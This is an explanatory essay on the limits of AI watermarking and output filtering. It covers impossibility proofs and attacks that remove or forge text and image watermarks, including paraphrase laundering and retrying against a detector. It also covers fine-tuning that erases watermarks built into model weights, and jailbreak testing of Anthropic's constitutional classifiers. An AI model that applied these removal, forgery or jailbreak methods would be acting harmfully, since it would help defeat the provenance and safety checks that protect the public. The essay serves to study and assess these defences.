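These experiments leave open whether someone could design a watermark that resists all such attacks. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that what it calls strong watermarks are impossible if two assumptions hold. A watermark is strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the output significantly worse. A weak watermark only has to survive particular changes, such as copying and pasting or a limited number of edits.

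The attacker in the proof has a prompt and a watermarked answer to it, but doesn't have the key and doesn't need to know which watermark the operator uses. The proof's assumptions concern what else the attacker can do.

1. They can judge quality, meaning that they can tell whether a changed answer is still at least as good a response to the prompt.
2. They can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. A long enough series of these changes must also be able to lead from any good answer to any other.

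The attacker makes a small change to the output, undoes it if the quality drops, and repeats this many times. This is a random walk through the set of good answers. After enough steps, the result has almost nothing to do with the original output.

The detector's accuracy then helps the attacker, because a useful detector rarely flags text that the marked system didn't produce. Zhang and colleagues express this as a limit ε on the share of possible keys with which the detector would flag any given text. The attacker never used the key, and the final text has almost no connection to the marked one, so the detector flags it with a probability of at most about ε. If ε is 1%, the attacker evades detection about 99% of the time. The simplest version of the theorem guarantees only half of that, (1 − ε)/2, because it assumes only that the walk works for starting answers of at least median quality.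 If the walk works for nearly all starting answers, the success rate approaches 1 − ε.

The attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning. A student who wants to hide an essay's origin can hand in a different essay that would get the same grade. The person in the running example has slightly less freedom, because the story must still accuse the right candidate, but they can include that requirement in their definition of quality.

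Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, which continued news articles for about 200 tokens under three watermarks. A much weaker model proposed the small changes, and other models judged the quality. The average z-score for the green-list watermark fell from 6.2 to 1.6, and the scores for the other two also fell below the usual level of statistical significance. GPT-4, which took no part in the attack, compared the texts before and after on a scale where −1 would mean it strongly preferred the original every time. The averages were between −0.07 and −0.09, so the loss of quality was small, at least in the successful attacks that GPT-4 scored. The same approach worked on two image watermarks, though it used a model nearly as good as the one under attack.

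The weaker model could not have written articles this good by itself. When Zhang and colleagues had it write 40 articles from the same openings, GPT-4 strongly preferred Llama 2's version every time. This supports the worry about laundering, because the attacker's model can be much worse than the service's.

### How far the argument reaches

The assumption that attackers can judge an output's quality seems fairly safe. Checking an answer is usually no harder than writing it, and checking becomes easier as models improve. Attackers can even use the watermarked model itself to grade outputs.

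The assumption about small changes is more doubtful. Good answers might form separate clusters, so that moving between them means passing through bad answers, which the attacker would reject. Zhang and colleagues reply that a watermark also needs many good answers to choose from, so a prompt with too few for the attack also has too few for the watermark. That is true of a question with a single right answer, but a large set of good answers could still be disconnected, and the theorem doesn't establish how many steps a real text would take. The experiments are better evidence than this reply that the walk works on ordinary prose.

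Delbianco and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't make every deployed watermark useless. It rules out a universal guarantee but allows limited ones, and they cite several later schemes that are provably robust to specified kinds of edits. The green-list test shows how such a guarantee can work. Suppose a 200-token passage has 160 green tokens and the list is the same throughout. The detector needs 129 green tokens to reach z = 4. Each replacement can remove at most one, so 31 replacements can't hide the watermark, even if the editor knows the whole list. If the list depends on the preceding token, one replacement can affect two positions, and the guarantee covers only 15 replacements.

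One of the three text watermarks that Zhang and colleagues removed has a guarantee of this type. Their attack doesn't contradict the guarantee, because it made more changes than the guarantee covers. A limited guarantee offers little protection against someone who will accept any equally good text, though it is useful against someone who wants to keep most of the original.

Zhang and colleagues mention that weak watermarks are also useful when there is no attacker, for keeping generated text out of training data and tracing an exact text or image to its source. A weak mark can also make cheating and misinformation more expensive or less convenient to produce. The paraphrase tests needed only free models and modest hardware, so the added expense and inconvenience shouldn't be overestimated. A weak mark probably matters most for the many people who would never think of removing it.

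In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) argue that an attacker who wants a fake photograph to pass as an ordinary picture must remove its watermark without leaving traces. They tested six attacks on image watermarks and trained a separate detector to recognise the output of each. With a target of 1% false positives, each detector found at least 99% of the processed images. A single detector for all six attacks found 97.6%. They also checked 750 images from five of the attacks individually, and only one image had lost its watermark, stayed close enough to the original and escaped the trace detector.

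Each detector was trained on many examples of the attack it was meant to detect, so the results don't show that a detector would recognise a new removal method. Attackers can also adapt to an existing detector. For one of the attacks, Goonatilake and Ateniese adjusted the images so that 99.97% of them got past the existing detector, though a newly trained one could again separate them perfectly from clean images. They also show that removal without traces is possible under idealised assumptions. The traces therefore make removal harder to hide today, but there is no proof that they will continue to do so.

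### Forgery

A forger might want to blame the operator for harmful content or make a genuine document look machine-made. A candidate's real statement would lose some credibility if a detector flagged it as AI-generated.

Signed metadata is well protected against forgery because a forger without the organisation's private key can't produce a valid signature. Watermarks are less well protected. *Exploring Weaknesses of Generative Image Watermarks against Latent Frequency Masking* (2026) cites work in which researchers both forged and removed image watermarks without access to the system's internals. A forger can imitate a text watermark by collecting many marked answers from a service, learning which word choices the key makes more likely, and writing new text that follows the same pattern.

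Jovanović and colleagues tried to forge SynthID-Text's watermark using 30,000 requests. They counted a forgery as successful if the text was high-quality and fooled a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate. Forgeries of two leading green-list schemes had succeeded more than 80% of the time. Making the lists depend on more preceding tokens reduced the success rate to 15%, the tournament reduced it to 9%, and the rule that skips repeated contexts reduced it to 4%. With 90,000 requests, the rate rose back to 15%. The forged texts also contained statistical clues that a separate test could detect, given enough text.

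A longer context makes the mark harder to forge because the forger has many more combinations to learn, but it also makes the mark easier to remove by editing the text, as the last column of the earlier table shows. A single fixed list survives editing well but is easier to reverse-engineer. The right choice depends on whether the operator is more worried about failing to detect its model's text or about having other text wrongly attributed to its model.

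Human work can carry a genuine AI mark without any forgery. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press office that uses Claude to tidy up, translate or format a press release could end up with an AI signature on a document that people wrote. The same can happen with files, because Anthropic attaches its credential to files Claude has processed as well as those it created. Someone who wanted to discredit a candidate's statement could have Claude translate it and then circulate the translation with its valid watermark. A detector result can support the claim that Claude processed the text, but it can't show who came up with the content.

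### Who should have the detector?

A detector that anyone can use helps both the fact-checker who receives the fake story and the person who made it. Suppose a paraphrase leaves the mark detectable 35% of the time, as in one of the tests above. Without a detector, the person who made the story has to publish it and accept a 35% risk. With one, they can test each paraphrase and try again if the mark is still detectable. If the attempts were independent, three in a row would all leave the mark detectable about 4% of the time. Attempts on the same text are probably not independent, but the advantage is still large.

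Forgers gain even more from access to a detector. At a success rate of 4–15%, most forgeries fail, and without a detector the forger can't tell which ones. With one, a forger would need about 7 to 25 attempts on average to find a forgery that works. A detector that returns a score helps more than one that answers yes or no, because the attacker can see whether each change brings them closer to success.

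But keeping the detector private doesn't prevent removal. Both the attack in the impossibility proof and ordinary paraphrasing work without access to it. Secrecy mainly prevents attackers from confirming that they have succeeded, but it also limits what honest outsiders can check. Nemecek and colleagues note that if a company's detector wrongly flags someone's writing, that person can challenge the result only through the company. Independent researchers also can't measure how well the deployed watermark survives editing. The tests of SynthID-Text described above used open-source versions, which may have different settings from Gemini's or Claude's.

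Google hasn't published the detection software for SynthID-Image, but users can ask Gemini to check an image. *MarkNull* used this service to confirm that its attack had worked. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their text detectors to approved users. The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to the marking rules, allows such limits on text detectors, citing the risk that unreliable results could mislead people. Verified experts with a legitimate need must still be able to get useful access, and the limits are supposed to end once text detection is reliable enough.

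Nemecek and colleagues suggest giving accredited organisations a detector that reports scores, and having companies publish their settings, such as how strong the watermark is and when the software switches it off. They argue this wouldn't help attackers, because the attacks that work don't use that information. It would at least let outsiders check how much of a company's output is marked.

Cryptography can make a positive detection result more trustworthy. In some schemes, anyone can check a mark with a public key but can't use that key to forge one. *VOW* (2026) describes another design, in which outsiders can verify that a detection result matches a key the provider committed to earlier. These designs don't make the mark harder to remove. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna paraphrased the test passages in *VOW*, detection was low for every scheme shown.

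### The removal tools of August 2026

Developers were offering tools to remove Claude's text watermark within days of Anthropic announcing it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it* that the most popular came from Guillaume Meyer, a Paris entrepreneur who said the first version took about five hours to build. Meyer says he supports attribution but objects that the watermark doesn't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it only helped edit.

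SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic's Claude update* (2026) reports that the tools often removed only metadata or hidden characters, which is easier than what many of their names suggested. Deleting hidden characters has no effect on Claude's text watermark, which doesn't use any. Removing that watermark takes substantial rewriting, and Meyer and other developers admitted at the time that this part of their tools didn't work yet.

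Later versions of Meyer's tool use another AI model to rewrite the text more aggressively. Digital Trends' *This GitHub project wants to strip AI watermarks from your content* notes that the tool's documentation calls the rewriting "best effort", doesn't guarantee that a company's detector will miss the result, and warns that tone and precision may change. The Indian Express notes that the rewriting is likely to work only if the other model doesn't add its own watermark.

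The paraphrase experiments suggest that thoroughly rewriting text with an unmarked model would often remove the watermark. But the toolmakers couldn't demonstrate this on Claude's text, because Anthropic hadn't released a detector. Someone who buys a tool to remove a visible logo can see whether it worked, but most people who use these text tools can't check whether the watermark is gone, because as of December 2026 Anthropic still offers its text detector only in private preview.

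## Can a watermark be built into the weights?

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can leave out a watermark that the sampler adds. *The Stable Signature* (2023) points out that users of the image generator Stable Diffusion only had to disable one line of the published code to do this. A developer who wants marked output has to change the weights so that an ordinary sampler, with no key or special settings, produces marked text or images. Operators who do nothing special would then mark all of the model's output, even if they don't know about the watermark.

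This would mostly help with indifferent operators. In the running example, it would also catch a careless person who generates the fake story at home with an unmodified open-weight model.

### What the mark has to withstand

According to *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, a watermark in the weights has to be detectable in ordinary output, leave its quality about as good as before, and be durable, meaning that it survives changes to the weights. Durability differs from surviving edits to a finished text, because a change to the weights affects everything the model writes afterwards.

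An attacker who has the parameters can remove the watermark once and publish the clean model for everyone, while an attacker who has only the outputs must clean each text or image separately. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) studied both kinds of attacker on image generators and found that one who controlled the parameters and had 200 unmarked images could remove every watermark they tested.

Most people who change a model's weights aren't thinking about watermarks at all. Four kinds of change are common.

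1. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware.
2. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, also to save memory.
3. Merging combines the weights of two models, for example by averaging them, to get the skills of both.
4. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new data, such as maths problems. It can adjust all the weights, or only a small add-on in a cheaper method called LoRA.

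*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* tested these changes on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, after watermarking it in several ways. One method trains the model to imitate a green-list watermark. Another, from *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), gives every token a secret bias. A third, GaussMark, adds random noise to some of the model's existing weights. The table shows the share of watermarked 200-token texts that each detector found while wrongly flagging 5% of unmarked texts.

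| Change to the marked model | Imitated green list | Secret biases | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 98–99% | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 93% | 68% |
| Fine-tuning on maths, all weights, 2,500 steps | 55% | 51% | 66% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, LoRA, 500 steps | 76% | 94% | 86% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, all weights, 500 steps | 35% | 24% | 48% |
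| Fine-tuning on web text, all weights, 2,500 steps | 22% | 23% | 29% |

Quantization and pruning tools are designed to preserve the model's behaviour, so they preserve the mark too. Fine-tuning on web text, by contrast, trains the model to predict unmarked text, and the model gradually stops producing the mark. Each figure is based on only 100 texts, so small differences between the methods mean little, but the drop from 99% to under 30% is much too large to be chance.

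### Training a model to imitate the mark

A developer can build in a green-list watermark through a kind of training called distillation. They train a copy of the model on millions of tokens of text until it gives each token about the probability that a watermarking sampler would, such as 88% for "overcast" in the earlier example. The copy then produces more green tokens than chance would, even with an ordinary sampler, and the original key and detector still work.

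The copy can only learn fairly simple rules. If the green list depends on one preceding token, each common token appears often enough in training for the copy to learn which words should follow it. When Xue and colleagues made the list depend on two preceding tokens, the detector scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Developers who use this method therefore mostly choose one preceding token or a single fixed list, which outsiders can reverse-engineer more easily.

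Forgery matters less with open weights than with a hosted service, because anyone who has the weights can make the model write text with a real watermark on any subject. Detecting the watermark can therefore help identify the model, but not who ran it.

A model can also pick up a watermark without anyone planning it, if its developer trains it on another model's marked output. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter student on 200,000 questions and answers written by a marked model, then looked for the mark in a million tokens of the student's output. When the green list depended on one preceding token, the mark was unmistakable. With two it was still clear (a p-value of about 10⁻²³), and with three it was no longer detectable. SynthID-Text's mark was undetectable with two preceding tokens.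 Since SynthID-Text generally uses four, a student trained on a similar amount of its output probably wouldn't inherit a detectable mark. Pan and colleagues also found that the student's owner can estimate an inherited mark and cancel it out.

The effect of imitation on quality varies between experiments. A common measure is perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts the text, so a rise usually means less natural writing. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, Xue and colleagues measured a rise from 3.6 to 4.9 and almost no loss of accuracy on four standard tests, with 83% detection at 1% false positives. In *WoE Wrote It?*, the same approach lowered the accuracy of two other models by about 5 to 6 percentage points. Both sets of figures come from researchers promoting a rival method, who may not have tuned the imitation as carefully as they could.

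Its durability is a bigger problem. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) watermarked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and then fine-tuned it on maths, German or French, as an ordinary user might. At a 1% false-positive rate, detection fell from about 98% to 15–25% on text in the fine-tuning subject and to 28–40% on other text. A company that fine-tuned a model to write German would therefore leave most of its German text without a detectable watermark.

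Scharff and colleagues' own method helps a watermark survive merging. At each training step, they temporarily mix the marked model with its unmarked original in random proportions, and train the marked model so that the mixture still produces the watermark. With one widely used merging method, this raised detection after a merge by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. Merging two fine-tuned descendants of the marked model also produced a stronger mark than either had alone. This is useful because people have shared over 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face, the main website for open models. But the method repairs some of the damage from fine-tuning only if someone later merges the models.

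Training on far more marked text also helps. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* compared about 40 million tokens with 9 billion on GPT-2, a small older model. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on maths, the detection rate at 1% false positives was 48% with the smaller amount and 81–91% with the larger. After fine-tuning on web text, the gain was smaller, from 47% to 57–63%. Training a large modern model on that much more marked text would be expensive, and nobody knows whether it would bring the same benefit.

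### A secret bias for every token

Christ and colleagues' method is simpler to build in because it needs no training. Before a language model chooses a token, its last layer gives every token a score. That layer can include a bias for each token, which is a constant added to the token's score in every context. The developer draws a random number for each token from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε, and adds it to that token's bias. These numbers are the watermark's key. Adding 0.6 to the bias for "overcast" multiplies its odds by about 1.8 in every context, and subtracting 0.3 from the bias for "grey" lowers its odds by about a quarter.

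To check a text, the detector lists the different tokens in it and adds up their secret numbers. In unmarked text, the positive and negative numbers roughly cancel. In marked text, tokens with high numbers turn up more often. Their numbers average about ε² in the best case, where the model has many equally good choices for each token. Suppose ε = 0.5 and a text has 64 different tokens. Unmarked text would score about 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √64 = 4. Marked text would score about 64 × 0.25 = 16, which is four standard deviations higher. Real marked text scores less, because the model often has few good choices for the next token.

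Christ and colleagues tested the method on two versions of OPT, an open model family from Meta, with stories, essays and code of about 300 tokens. On the 1.3-billion-parameter version, with ε at 0.5 or more, the detector found at least 80% of the marked responses that had 20 or more different tokens. Another language model gave the writing similar scores with and without the mark.

The main attraction is a proof that the mark is unremovable, which relies on the attacker seeing the published biases but not the original ones. As far as the attacker can tell, each original bias is normally distributed around its published value with standard deviation ε, independently for every token. The theorem measures a model's quality by how close its biases are to the originals.

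To remove the mark, the attacker has to move the biases back towards the original. With a vocabulary of n tokens, there are n independent directions to move in, and the attacker doesn't know which combination leads back, so a large move will be almost entirely perpendicular to the direction back. The proof shows that removal takes a change about √(n / log n) times as large as the watermark itself, which is roughly 60 times for 50,000 tokens if the constants are ignored. A change of that size would ruin the model before it removed the mark.

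This part of the proof concerns a detector that can inspect the weights. A further theorem shows that text from the altered model also carries the mark if it has enough different tokens, enough freedom in word choice and high enough quality. That theorem covers only attackers who change the biases in the last layer, not those who fine-tune the rest of the model. Christ and colleagues argue informally that a broader attack could be turned into one on the biases, but they leave the proof to future work.

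The guarantee is also weak for texts of normal length. The formula limits the chance of missing a marked text to e^(−ε⁴T), where T is the number of distinct tokens. With ε = 0.3, this limit is too high to be of much use until T reaches about 125, and most of the test responses had fewer than 100.

The experiments are more encouraging than the formula, at least against crude attacks. On the larger OPT model, detection stayed above 80% for ε of 0.6 or more when the added random noise was as large as the watermark. With twice as much noise and ε = 1, the detector still identified at least half of the responses, even though their quality score had fallen to 0 out of 100.

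Most open models don't fit the theorem's assumption. Xue and colleagues note that the usual versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral have no biases in the last layer, so the developer would have to add them. An attacker would then know that the original biases were all zero and could delete the added ones.

### OpenMark and later changes to the weights

OpenMark, which Xue and colleagues released with their OpenMarkX toolkit, trains the model to imitate a watermark, as ordinary distillation does, but also adjusts the watermark during training. In ordinary distillation, the model never quite learns the green-list rule, but the detector still tests for that rule. OpenMark trains a small second network alongside the language model. This network reads the previous ten words and assigns a preference to every possible next token. Training adjusts both networks, so the pattern moves towards one that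 the language model can learn, and the detector tests for that final pattern.

OpenMark also prepares the weights for later changes. Xue and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary text erases a mark mainly through the red tokens in it. They therefore generate text with the pattern reversed, so that it favours the wrong tokens, and calculate which way training on it would push the weights. In simplified form, the model's training minimises

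L_mark(θ) + β [L_anti(θ) − L_anti(θ′)]

θ is the current weights, and θ′ is the weights after one small step in the erasing direction. L_mark measures how badly the model imitates the watermark, and L_anti measures how badly it imitates the reversed one. The bracketed term is large if that single step would bring the model much closer to the reversed watermark, so training favors weights where the step has little effect. The constant β sets how much this term counts relative to learning the watermark.

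On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, OpenMark's detector caught 92% of the marked model's 200-token texts at a 1% false-positive rate. Perplexity rose from 3.6 to 4.2, less than with an imitated green list, and accuracy on four tests fell by at most 0.43 percentage points. Detection fell to 43% after 300 steps of fine-tuning on maths and 17% after 1,500, compared with 20% and 8% for the imitated green list. Merging the marked model equally with the unmarked original reduced detection to 28%. OpenMark's training therefore makes the mark more durable, but after a modest amount of ordinary fine-tuning the detector still misses about five in six texts.

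### Writing the rule into the last layer

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) puts the whole watermarking rule into the language model's last layer without adding biases. The input to this layer is a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. The layer multiplies the hidden state by a large matrix to get one score for each possible next token. OpenStamp adds another matrix to this matrix, which has the effect of three steps.

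1. It transforms the hidden state so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers.
2. It uses the result to select one of a fixed number of green lists, or a blend of several.
3. It raises the scores of the green tokens.

Each step is a matrix multiplication, so the developer can combine all three into one matrix and add it to the weights before release. This leaves no separate watermarking component that someone could switch off. The green list depends on the meaning of the preceding text, not its exact words, so a paraphrase will often produce the same list.

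The detector runs a text through both the marked model and the secret original, and measures how much more likely the marked model was to write it. With Llama 2, this found at least 99.9% of marked 200-token texts at 1% false positives. After another model had paraphrased the texts, it still found 91%, or 79% for texts from Mistral-7B. The watermark didn't measurably change accuracy on three standard tests, but it raised perplexity, for example from 13.1 to 15.9 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 6.2 to 7.1 on phi-4.

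Quantization had no effect on detection. Bakshi and colleagues also fine-tuned the marked models to follow instructions, as many users do after downloading a model. Afterward, the detector still identified nearly all of the news articles, but only 70% of Llama 2's answers to instructions and 45% of Mistral-7B's. The rates for answers matter more because most people use chat models by giving them instructions.

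To imitate an attacker, researchers fine-tuned the marked models on about 60 million tokens of web text. Every watermark they compared became harder to detect, but OpenStamp's remained the easiest to detect. They also replaced the last layer with a new one and trained it. After 800 million tokens, the model's perplexity was still 352, compared with 15 before, so this attack would be slow and expensive.

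A much easier attack is possible if the original weights are public. The attacker can subtract the original matrix from the marked one to get the watermark, or just use the original model. Bakshi and colleagues state that the method doesn't apply to such models. They released marked versions of four popular open models, which are useful for research, but anyone who wants an unmarked version can download the original. A developer who uses OpenStamp for a new model has to keep the unmarked last layer secret for as long as the watermark matters.

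*WoE Wrote It?* instead hides the mark in the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. Many recent language models have this design, in which each token passes through only a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. The owner secretly picks three experts and trains them to favour a green list. To check a text, the owner runs it through their own copy of the model to see where those experts are active, then tests whether the tokens that follow are on the green list unusually often. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the three experts are among 1,020 candidates, and disabling all 1,020 would badly damage the model.

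Across eight models, the detector found 92.5% of watermarked 300-token texts at a 1% false positive rate. Watermarking raised perplexity by 14% on average and lowered test accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. After an attacker who knew the method but not the secret key fine-tuned the model for 1,000 steps, the detector still found 60–66% of texts. It also found 79–81% of texts from a student model that learned from the watermarked model. This is the best result so far against deliberate removal, although the attacker didn't have the original model.

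The same work also found that when the threshold was set using only the unmarked model's own text, the detector for one model wrongly flagged 4–5% of human writing and of text from other models, instead of the intended 1%. The final version sets the threshold using four kinds of unmarked text, including text from a harmless fine-tuned relative of the same model, and keeps the false-positive rate close to 1%. OpenStamp's score has a similar weakness, because its typical value on unmarked text depends on where the text came from.

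### Marks in an image decoder

Stable Diffusion and similar generators first make an image in a compressed form, which a part of the model called the decoder turns into pixels. *The Stable Signature* trains the decoder to add the watermark. The developer starts with a network that can extract hidden messages from images, chooses a message, and fine-tunes the decoder until the network can extract that message from every image the decoder produces. The training also penalises visible changes. The model's structure and the diffusion process stay the same. A developer can give each group of customers a decoder with a different message, and later identify which group's copy made an image.

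Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Signature is Unstable*, removed the mark by fine-tuning the model, without losing image quality.

Later research has improved the mark. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) trains a decoder to imitate a watermark that another program adds to the compressed image. After various changes to the finished images, the detector read 94.4% of the watermark's bits correctly, compared with 95.2% for the original program, and image quality was about the same. When the decoder was trained to imitate a watermark in the pixels instead, the detector read only 51.4% of the bits correctly, barely better than guessing. These tests altered only the images, so they don't show whether the new mark would survive the fine-tuning that removed Stable Signature.

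### Which operators do these results cover?

An operator who runs the model unchanged is the easiest case. For text, the newer methods usually detect the watermark in more than 90% of passages of 200 to 300 tokens, and quantizing the model makes little difference. These results apply to the third setup in the running example, where the person runs an unmodified model at home, but they don't account for changes the person makes to the story afterwards. When Xue and colleagues had another open model paraphrase OpenMark's texts, detection dropped from 92% to 32%.

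An operator who fine-tunes for ordinary reasons may remove most of the mark without knowing that it existed. This could easily have happened at the website in the fourth setup, which runs modified weights. Its operator might have no objection to watermarks and have trained the model to write better news articles. A fact-checker who finds no mark on the fake story can therefore conclude little about whether a marked model wrote it.

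An operator who wants to remove the mark can use the same fine-tuning, choose the data that erases the mark fastest, and train for longer. Researchers disagree on where ordinary use ends and an attack begins. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* treats training on web text as a common modification, while Bakshi and colleagues use it to simulate an attack. The table shows what researchers have tested for each kind of operator, and what has to stay secret for the method to work as intended.

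| Method | Model unchanged | Ordinary changes | Deliberate removal | What has to stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitated green list | Tested | Quantization, pruning, merging, fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on web text | The key |
| Secret biases (Christ and colleagues) | Tested | Quantization, merging, fine-tuning | Random noise, plus a proof for changes to the biases | The key and the original biases |
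| OpenMark | Tested | Quantization, pruning, merging, fine-tuning | The same changes | The detector and the unmarked model |
| OpenStamp | Tested | Quantization, instruction tuning | Fine-tuning on web text, replacing the last layer | The original last layer |
| *WoE Wrote It?* | Tested | Quantization | Fine-tuning, disabling experts, training a student model | The key and the unmarked model |

Most of these methods work only if the unmarked model stays private, so a developer has to add the mark before the first release. Marking a model that is already public achieves little, because anyone can compare the two versions and see exactly which weights changed. The same comparison would be possible if the unmarked version of a new model leaked.

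Even a perfectly durable mark would apply only to new models. People can keep using every unmarked model already released. As new models improve, the old ones will become less attractive for difficult work such as programming, but an older model may still be good enough to write a short fake news story. The person in the running example could download one.

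## What do output filters cover, and who can leave them out?

An output filter is supposed to stop the person in the running example from getting the fake story or photograph, whereas a watermark would at best help someone trace it after the person has published it. Filters run in software around the model, so a company can update them quickly and offer the same weights with stricter filters for some customers than for others. For the same reason, an operator who doesn't want a filter can run the model without one.

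### The layers of a filtered service

A request to a well-protected hosted service goes through up to four checks.

1. An input classifier, usually a smaller model, reads the prompt and can block it before the main model starts.
2. The main model may refuse because of its refusal training.
3. An output classifier reads the answer, often while the model is still writing it, and can cut it off partway.
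4. Account monitoring examines the conversation afterwards, ideally together with others from the same account, and can lead to a human review or a ban.

Only refusal training is in the weights. The operator has to run everything else.

A classifier can mistakenly block a harmless request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). Most classifiers give each request a score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which to block. A lower threshold reduces false negatives but causes more false positives.

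Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests. The input classifier misses 20% of harmful requests, the model fails to refuse 50%, and the output classifier misses 10%. If these errors are independent, 200 requests get past the input classifier, the model answers 100 of them, and 10 answers reach the user. But a well-disguised request may get past all three. If the 100 requests that the output classifier would miss are also ones that the other two miss, 100 answers reach the user, as many as with the output classifier alone. Adding classifiers can also block more harmless requests. Two classifiers that each wrongly block 0.5% of harmless requests will together block up to 1%.

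### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic describes one such system in detail in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The paper considers an attacker who has no scientific training, wants help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and can only send prompts. This person would need detailed, correct answers to a long series of questions and couldn't recognise a wrong one. The classifiers are therefore meant to defend against universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a field, and a single harmful answer doesn't count as failure.

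The developers write a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then writes examples of both kinds, and software translates, rephrases and disguises them. The developers train the classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger, they change the list and retrain the classifiers.

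Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get it to answer ten questions and could earn up to $15,000 per report. Automated graders compared each answer with one that a model without safeguards would have given. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody submitted a method that got all ten questions answered in at least half as much detail. Nine of the 113 reports described methods that reached that level on more than six questions. One apparent success came from a bug that sent users up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

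The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, too much for any company to accept in a product. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more lenient version. The often-quoted figures, a 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals and 23.7% more computing, come from this version. It was tested only with automated attacks, so the result against human attackers applies only to the much stricter prototype.

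Sharma and colleagues also replayed a random sample of the attackers' prompts with different layers switched on. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training, 14% with refusal training, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with an output classifier as well. Refusal training did little here, but these prompts came from people trying to get around it. The success rate was low even without safety training, probably because many attackers had changed the questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful.

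*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to a design whose output classifier never saw the user's question. Further testing of the older design had found answers that looked harmless unless read alongside the question. Attacks that got around the classifiers also tended to make the model perform worse. With two attacks of another kind, the model's score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other.

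The new system judges question and answer together. A linear probe, a calculation on the main model's internal activity that takes very little compute, checks everything as the model writes. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. This saves money and makes the two less likely to share the same errors. Two text classifiers tended to rank the same attacks as suspicious, while the probe's rankings differed more from theirs, so combining the probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers did.

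| | Prototype, 2025 | Lenient version, 2025 | Production system, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | People, over 3,000 hours | 5,681 automated attempts | People, about 1,700 hours |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Over 95% blocked, against 14% without classifiers | No universal jailbreak; one attack answered more than five of eight questions |
| Refusals | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 0.05% of traffic |
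| Added computing | Higher, since the classifiers were larger models | 23.7% | About 1% |

The drop in refusals and cost is large. The gain in robustness is less certain because it is based on very few discovered weaknesses. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older design and one in 198,000 attempts on the new one. If the new system were no better than the old, attackers would find about 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and would have about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

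A universal jailbreak may still exist even if nobody wins a bounty for finding one. Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty for the first generation of classifiers had produced a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues mention that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### A filter covers only its own subject

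All of these results are about weapons. A classifier with this constitution isn't designed to block a story about a candidate taking an envelope of cash, so the hosted app in the running example would need another filter for election fraud or fake photographs of real people.

That filter would also need a stricter definition of failure. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the value of their classifiers with a multi-step process in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the process has ten steps and the chances are independent, the attacker gets all ten answers only about 0.6% of the time. But someone who wants to damage a candidate needs only one convincing photograph, and with a 60% chance per attempt, they would probably have it by the second try.

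Filters that cover more subjects tend to produce more false positives. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. Flagged requests go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is told. This happened in less than 5% of sessions, and Anthropic acknowledged that some of the flagged requests would be harmless. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch, though Anthropic fixed this within days.

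### When the operator changes

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable is for everyone, and its filters block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is for vetted people and organisations, and its filters are looser in those fields. Whether a user can get help with a dangerous task therefore depends on which filters Anthropic applies to their account.

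A company can also leave its filters off when it shouldn't. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were off for these chats for 11 months. Most of the chats were probably harmless, but the filters, despite their good test results, checked none of them.

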